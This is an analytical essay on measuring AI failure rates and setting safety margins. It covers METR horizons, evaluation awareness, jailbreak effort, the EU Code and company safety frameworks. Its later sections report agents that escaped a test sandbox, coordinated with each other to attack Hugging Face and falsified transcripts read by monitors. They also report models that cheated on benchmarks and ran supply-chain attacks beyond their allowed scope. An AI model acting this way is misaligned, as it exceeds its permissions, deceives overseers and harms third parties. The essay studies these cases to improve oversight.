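| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds |

The last column is extrapolated far beyond two data points, at 50% and 80%, and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A lognormal curve, the kind used earlier for ladders, gives 25 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 7. The column also makes Claude Opus 4.5 look less reliable than GPT-5 on very short tasks, but this may only be an effect of extrapolating a flatter curve so far.

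METR does not report 99% horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% requires about 300 different tasks of similar length without any failures. METR describes its whole suite, across all lengths, as "over a hundred" tasks.

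The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows that the chance of success changes very gradually with task length. Halving a task of 4 hours 49 minutes raises Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success only from 50% to 60%, so making a task a little shorter won't make the result reliable. By contrast, the careless factory's ladders are 99% reliable at about 100 kg, more than half their median capacity.

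The curve is flat partly because tasks of the same length differ so much in how hard they are for the model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of solving every task, three attempts at each would solve 87.5% of them. With the actual split, and even odds on the mixed third, three attempts would solve 62.5%, and no number of attempts would solve more than two thirds. The failure envelope therefore depends on the type of work as well as its length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

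### When the test tasks became too easy

To find where a model fails, METR needs tasks the model can't do. In January 2026 it moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

The larger suite was soon too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Similarly, engineers who stop loading a wing before it breaks learn only that it can carry at least that much. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above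 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR said the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs by five leading models in its hacking tests.

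When the curve is flat, how evaluators score cheating has a large effect on the time horizon. Suppose a model with a curve like Claude Opus 4.5's succeeds 55% of the time at some task length, and 10 of those percentage points come from cheating. If evaluators count the cheating as failure and the curve keeps its slope, the 50% time horizon falls by about half.

METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper than the human only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where it estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. These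 results cover only one task, and METR calls its estimate of human cost very uncertain.

In September, METR (2026) used a version of the same contest as one of five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of METR's next update that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

Models reached the top of AISI's hardest hacking test even faster. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

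The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Twelve successes out of twelve are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The pass rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. The median successful run took 15 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 43 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

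### Do the results hold for real work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company without human help.

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures put the 50% point in October at between two and three hours, well below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice.

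Some of the gap may come from differences in how people time the tasks. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who already know the code, a task estimated at three hours might take a newcomer much longer. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Naam is therefore right that people shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in an office. His stronger claim, that the charts also misjudge the rate of progress, rests on only a few months of data from real work.

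OpenAI's figures also vary greatly by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A manager who knew only the average success rate would trust the agents too much to write this code and too little to monitor training.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to customers who send billions. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, the test will almost certainly miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict such failures with extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to predict floods.

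A language model's answers vary at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the five hundredth attempt. For each test request, the researchers therefore estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer, instead of recording a single pass or fail. They can do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.

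They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. If the scores behave like floods on a coast where ξ is zero, the points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line predicts the score of the worst request in a much larger set. For that worst request, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds.

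| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer to any one request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent 1,000 requests once each would probably see no harmful answer here and might conclude that the model was safe. But a set of 100,000 requests is forecast to be likely to include one that draws a harmful answer about once in every 15 tries.

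A model can also be unsafe at scale without any weak point. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten.

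The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. In most of the large errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points. In another experiment, a model received different standing instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do.

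Developers can check their forecasts more easily than hydrologists, who cannot wait 10,000 years to see whether a flood forecast was right. Jones and colleagues checked theirs by generating 100,000 requests. They tested extrapolations over about three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and they expect the method to work at that scale but have not shown it.

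The forecasts also assume that real requests resemble the test requests. A new kind of attack could make the forecasts wrong, just as a hurricane could exceed a flood forecast based only on records of winter storms. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and they suggest updating the forecast after release as real requests come in.

### A failure rate belongs to a set of conditions

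In September 2026 AISI published results from a simulated security test that limited what AI agents could attack and put no live systems at risk. GPT-6 Astra went outside those limits and completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

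AISI measured the 29.2% rate with the classifiers, separate programs that normally block such activity, switched off. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval. The 29.2% is therefore not a usable estimate for customers who have the classifiers switched on and are doing other work. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state more plainly which parts of the simulation were in scope.

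OpenAI's safety overview for Astra puts the two models in the opposite order. It says that OpenAI's evaluations show Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true. Suppose an older model breaks its rules in 6% of jobs with vague limits and 0.5% of jobs with clear ones, while a newer model does so in 30% and 0.1%. The newer model would still break its rules less often overall if nearly all jobs had clear limits.

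| Share of jobs with vague limits | Older model breaks its rules | Newer model breaks its rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56% of jobs | 0.40% of jobs |
| 5% | 0.78% of jobs | 1.6% of jobs |

The newer model is safer than the older one in the first row and twice as dangerous in the second, although the models are the same in both rows. An overall rate is useful only to someone whose mix of jobs resembles the one used to measure it. OpenAI makes the related point, in a September addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

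### How much effort do safeguards withstand?

A failure rate makes even less sense when someone is trying to cause the failure, so AISI also measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way round the protections of every system they tested.

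The expert time needed to defeat a safeguard is a measure of capacity, with time as the load, and it shows real improvement. A safeguard that takes several hours to defeat will stop many casual users. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak once can publish it for people with no skill. Expert hours may also be an unstable unit, because automation can replace them with computer time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems.

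### When a model can recognise a test

A levee responds the same way to water from a storm as to water from an engineer's pump. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in actual use, because tests often contain clues that they are tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness."

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1.1%, while the rate in real work is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 1.1% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 5%.

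The error can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for measuring this ability, points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra result. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute still thought it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

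There is good evidence that models can often tell tests from real use. An overview, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), reports that leading models have classified records of the two better than chance, though the best did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) searched six models for a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each type, the best pattern in each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures.

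It is much less clear whether this changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two findings that suggest a small effect. In one, only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions. In the other, models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests in which models took covert actions less often when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more often when researchers removed that reasoning.

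These results don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different models and different behaviours. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that people use "evaluation awareness" to refer to several abilities, and that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which ability was measured. Having the information that it is being tested, mentioning it and acting on it are separate behaviours in a model, and only acting on it makes a test result wrong.

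Developers can partly check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar for all but one set of tests, which suggests that the others looked fairly realistic. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate does not prove that the model was unaware of the test.

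### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Even realistic tests of single machines can miss failures that appear only when many of them run together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

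Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to Waymo's remote support to confirm its decision before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

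Suppose a fleet's remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour from its cars and normally receive 60. If a power cut raises this to 400, the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After two hours, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 40 minutes. The staff would just have kept up with 290 requests an hour, so the fleet has a cliff edge at 300. Testing a single car would not reveal this limit, however many junctions it crossed where the traffic lights were out, because the limit depends on how many cars ask for help at the same time.

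The assumption that cars need help independently of one another did not hold during the power cut. Stanford CIS noted in an analysis that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as separate.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular service, which Waymo's account does not mention. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach remote support at all. Fewer requests or more staff would reduce a backlog but would not help a car that has lost its connection, which needs to be able to get out of the way by itself.

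Waymo's main change addresses the backlog by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more worried about an earthquake, according to *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025). An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block streets with rubble and cut phone connections at the same time, so cars would need help more often and have more trouble getting it.

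## How should developers and regulators prepare for conditions they have not tested?

Testing one Waymo car could not have shown what a whole fleet would do in a power cut. AI agents can also behave differently in large numbers, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 while measuring how well two of its models could hack. Without being asked, agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

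### What OpenAI expected its test environment to contain

OpenAI described the environment in a technical report that August. Each agent had a separate workspace with no direct internet access and could install software only from an internal store. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Agents that got stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories.

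*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They used AI agents to read most of the records, and these agents were often unreliable.

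The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the motive.

The attack followed two months of warnings.

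| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | reached the internet during training, partly by sharing information | an internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | scanned the internal network during a hacking test | staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4 to 5 July | overloaded a supporting service that they had taken control of | took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
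| 8 to 13 July | reached the internet by another route and attacked Hugging Face | received an alert on 19 July and found the connection on 20 July |

### Too great a load or too weak a wall?

OpenAI had intended its controls to stop unauthorised connections to the internet, so an agent trying to get out was within the design basis. The controls failed because the software around them had flaws. In this respect the incident resembles the failure of the canal walls in New Orleans, which broke under less than their design load.

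But OpenAI had based the strictness of its controls on the threat as it understood it at the time, which did not include hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. A test with 100 agents has a 1% chance of at least one escape, while a test with 20,000 has an 86% chance. About two of the 20,000 would get out without any communication between agents, but if the agents can communicate, the first to get out can tell the others how.

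The incident therefore involved both a defect and a load beyond the design basis. By 7 July, however, that load was no longer new, because agents had already communicated, reached the internet and taken over a supporting service. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which describes May better than July. It concedes that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

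A test of a system's maximum ability needs an especially strong setup to hold the system. When Boeing bent a wing until it broke, the frame holding the wing had to be stronger than the wing. Similarly, OpenAI was testing a model to find out how capable it was, so the test environment had to be able to contain a model more capable than the company expected.

OpenAI has since changed its isolation, monitoring, training and incident response. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It has extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, and is setting thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training. Wijk and colleagues did not assess these changes, so the evidence that they work comes mainly from OpenAI.

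### The European safety margin

Developers can prepare for an unexpectedly capable model by stopping some distance short of the point where it would become dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires this of companies that sign it (final text reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). They must sort each "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. They must then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

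The Code says the margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". It must also allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if testers fail to bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards, which someone may get round, switch off or subvert

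The Code gives no number, unit or method, and the choice of method can decide the result. Suppose a company will not release a model that could complete more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 30%. The company estimates that better tools could add 10 percentage points after release, that testers may have missed 8 points of ability, and that the score has a sampling error of 5 points. If the company adds all three allowances to the score, it gets 53% and can't release the model. If it combines them as engineers combine independent random errors, the total allowance is √(10² + 8² + 5²), or about 14 points, which brings the score to 44%, and it can release the model.

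Simple addition is the better choice here because better tools and undetected ability both raise the true figure, so they can't cancel each other out. The Code does not state this. Uncertainty about safeguards is even harder to include. If a company measures its safeguards in hours of expert effort, it has no obvious way to convert those hours into percentage points. The Code also accepts purely verbal estimates of risk, such as "moderate", which provide no number from which to subtract a margin.

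The lack of a fixed margin is defensible because the tests are still changing, and a standard 20% on a poor test would mean little. A required method would be more useful. The European Commission has a taskforce of signatories, chaired by its AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently, and that group could publish worked examples.

Another provision comes closer to requiring a design basis. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that explains its margins and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its case for proceeding would no longer hold. An inspector can check that list against events. The timing is a weakness because the model that drove most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

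According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Many AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified level of ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

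Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% and the lowest was 8%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some gaps matter more than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. Frameworks that list only known dangers have the same weakness as TEPCO's tsunami simulations. Many promises also use phrases such as "may consider", so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken them.

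Several companies judge their risk partly by comparison with competitors. Suppose each company allows itself 10% more risk than the last rival to release a model. After ten releases, the accepted risk would be 2.6 times its starting level, even though no company went more than 10% beyond the one before it.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written rather than what they did, and gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the Emirati company G42's framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for each score.

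They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version drops a pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes the promise easier to keep, but it removes the required pause when competition is closest.

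Law may make some of these promises harder to abandon. Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They add that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

### Do safeguards fail together?

A company that can't trust any one safeguard will want several, preferably ones that don't fail for the same reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how far this is possible with alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing AI systems to behave as people intend.

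The paper compares seven techniques. One trains a model on ratings from people, and another uses ratings from an AI that follows written rules. Three are ways for people to supervise a system more capable than themselves: judging debates between AIs, letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, and breaking hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do. The sixth changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The last is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

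Dung and Mai then list seven conditions that might defeat these techniques and examine which conditions apply to which technique. Some conditions could affect many techniques. A developer may decide not to use a technique that makes its product slower or less capable, which could happen with almost any of them, and a sudden jump in AI ability could defeat several at once. A more specific condition is that people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. Debate would then fail, but changing a model's internal representations might still work.

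They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions but still differ noticeably. A weaker technique can therefore be the better one for developers to add. Suppose a company's current technique fails in 10% of situations. Technique A fails in only 5%, but the current technique fails in all of those too, so both fail 5% of the time. Technique B fails in 20%, independently of the current technique, so both fail only 2% of the time. The company should add technique B, although it fails four times as often as A.

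A developer may not be able to add every technique it wants. Dung and Mai point out that training on ratings fits easily into current methods, but debate assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI would need a different kind of training.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical. It shows which techniques might fail under the same condition, but not how likely that condition is. Two techniques may still make a good pair if the only condition under which both might fail is very unlikely. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, testing and outside controls, which Dung and Mai regard as promising additional layers and which mattered most in July.

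Monitors can share weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. If several monitors rely on the same record, an agent that can alter it can deceive them all, so at least one monitor should collect its evidence somewhere the agent can't reach.

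### Stopping before anyone is sure

On 27 June OpenAI's alarm worked, but the staff on call let the test continue. A rule about when to stop might have changed that decision, though a better alarm would not have.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the work. This changes the default from continuing a test to stopping it. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and a break-in costs $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents a break-in is above 1 in 2,500, which is far below the level at which most people would feel sure something was wrong.

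OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in the next incident, because OpenAI revised it after studying this one.

Stop rules also need to apply during training. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, OpenAI found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings for tools it was not meant to use, and that training sometimes rewarded this. A review shortly before release would have come too late.

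Developers could therefore write a safety case before training or testing continues. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that such cases usually make: the model lacks a dangerous ability, controls would prevent harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. On 7 July OpenAI would have struggled to make any of them. It was running the test to measure a dangerous ability. It had repaired the known flaws in its controls, but agents had just exploited others that nobody knew about. It had also not yet reviewed the training records, where the misbehaviour was later found.

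Developers can also specify in a safety case what would invalidate it, as they do when they tie claims to a validated envelope. If OpenAI's case had included the claim that agents could not contact one another, the first message between them would have invalidated the case, without anyone having to judge how serious the message was.

### Reporting and emergency plans

After the agents were stopped, OpenAI still had to remove accounts they had created, rebuild a compromised cluster of computers and help trace stolen credentials. A reactor likewise needs cooling after it shuts down. An emergency plan for an AI system has to cover this later work as well as the shutdown.

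Preparation also has to cover people outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents might be responsible. The EU Code requires companies to report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But a company can't meet a reporting deadline for an incident it doesn't know it caused. It could find out sooner by keeping records that let a victim match an attack to its models, and by giving outsiders a contact who can act on those records.

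By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another version they had missed. A drill could reveal such a problem with little effort. The company would pick a model, order a complete shutdown and time how long it took to find every copy.

Companies also need to learn why an incident happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could do shorter ones to publish the basic facts sooner.

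### When warnings do not reach the right people

OpenAI's plan includes naming who can order a pause, because the warnings before July had reached different groups. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, and other staff handled the alert in June. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages in early July.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy) that after most disasters, investigators find that someone had known about the hazard but the organisation had not acted. Before the Challenger accident, for example, people in several teams knew that the shuttle's seals were a risk, but nobody put their knowledge together.

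Incentives make this worse. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing, under business pressure, told regulators a new system in the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it assumes an environment that contained last year's model will also contain this year's.

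Developers can build a biased model even when they are trying to avoid bias. One company that was explicitly concerned about bias built a model to find patients who needed extra care. It used past medical spending to measure how ill people were. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated Black patients' needs.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, reviews after near misses, and rewards for habitual critics. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Kroll and colleagues also warn that risk management can become a ritual that people perform for its own sake, and a company could easily treat a safety framework or an EU report that way.

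They go too far in suggesting that technical measures such as filters and adversarial testing often confuse safety with better performance. Stronger isolation would have helped OpenAI in June, as would better communication. They are more convincing when they criticise the "Swiss cheese" picture of layered safeguards, which Dung and Mai use. That picture treats failures as random, whereas the agents in July were actively searching for holes.

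### How far do the engineering comparisons hold?

Some critics think AI developers should not borrow much from levee and reactor engineering. One danger is false precision, where a company could multiply several guesses together, announce that an escape has a one in a million chance, and stop worrying. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations doing this with the failure rates of components.

Developers and regulators should use risk estimates for the decisions those estimates can support. Suppose a company knows only that a new safeguard fails between 1% and 30% of the time, independently of its existing safeguards. The company can't certify that its system is safe, but it knows that adding the safeguard will cut the risk by at least 70%.

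A stronger objection is that strict isolation slows researchers, who need software packages and sometimes web access, and so tempts them to skip it. OpenAI's answer is to apply the strictest limits only to high-risk work, which seems sensible if it can identify that work in advance. A developer that considers only its own expenses and losses will still spend too little on precautions, because other companies may bear much of the damage, as Hugging Face did.

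The most serious objection is the lack of failure data. Aircraft engineers could base their safety factor on years of flying, while AI developers may replace a model within months. Stelling and colleagues add that some AI accidents could be irreversible, and that models might hide dangerous abilities from testers. They conclude that AI companies need to act earlier than older industries did, not that they should ignore those industries. Kroll and colleagues doubt that AI is so different. Lessons about organisations do seem to carry over well, but one model's failure rates are a poor guide to the next model's.

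Developers can collect more data without waiting for disasters by sharing reports of near misses. If one near miss in 20 turns into a serious incident, sharing these reports gives the industry about 20 times as many cases to learn from. OpenAI had at least three near misses in the two months before the attack. If other companies had known about them, they could have checked their own test environments for the same weaknesses.
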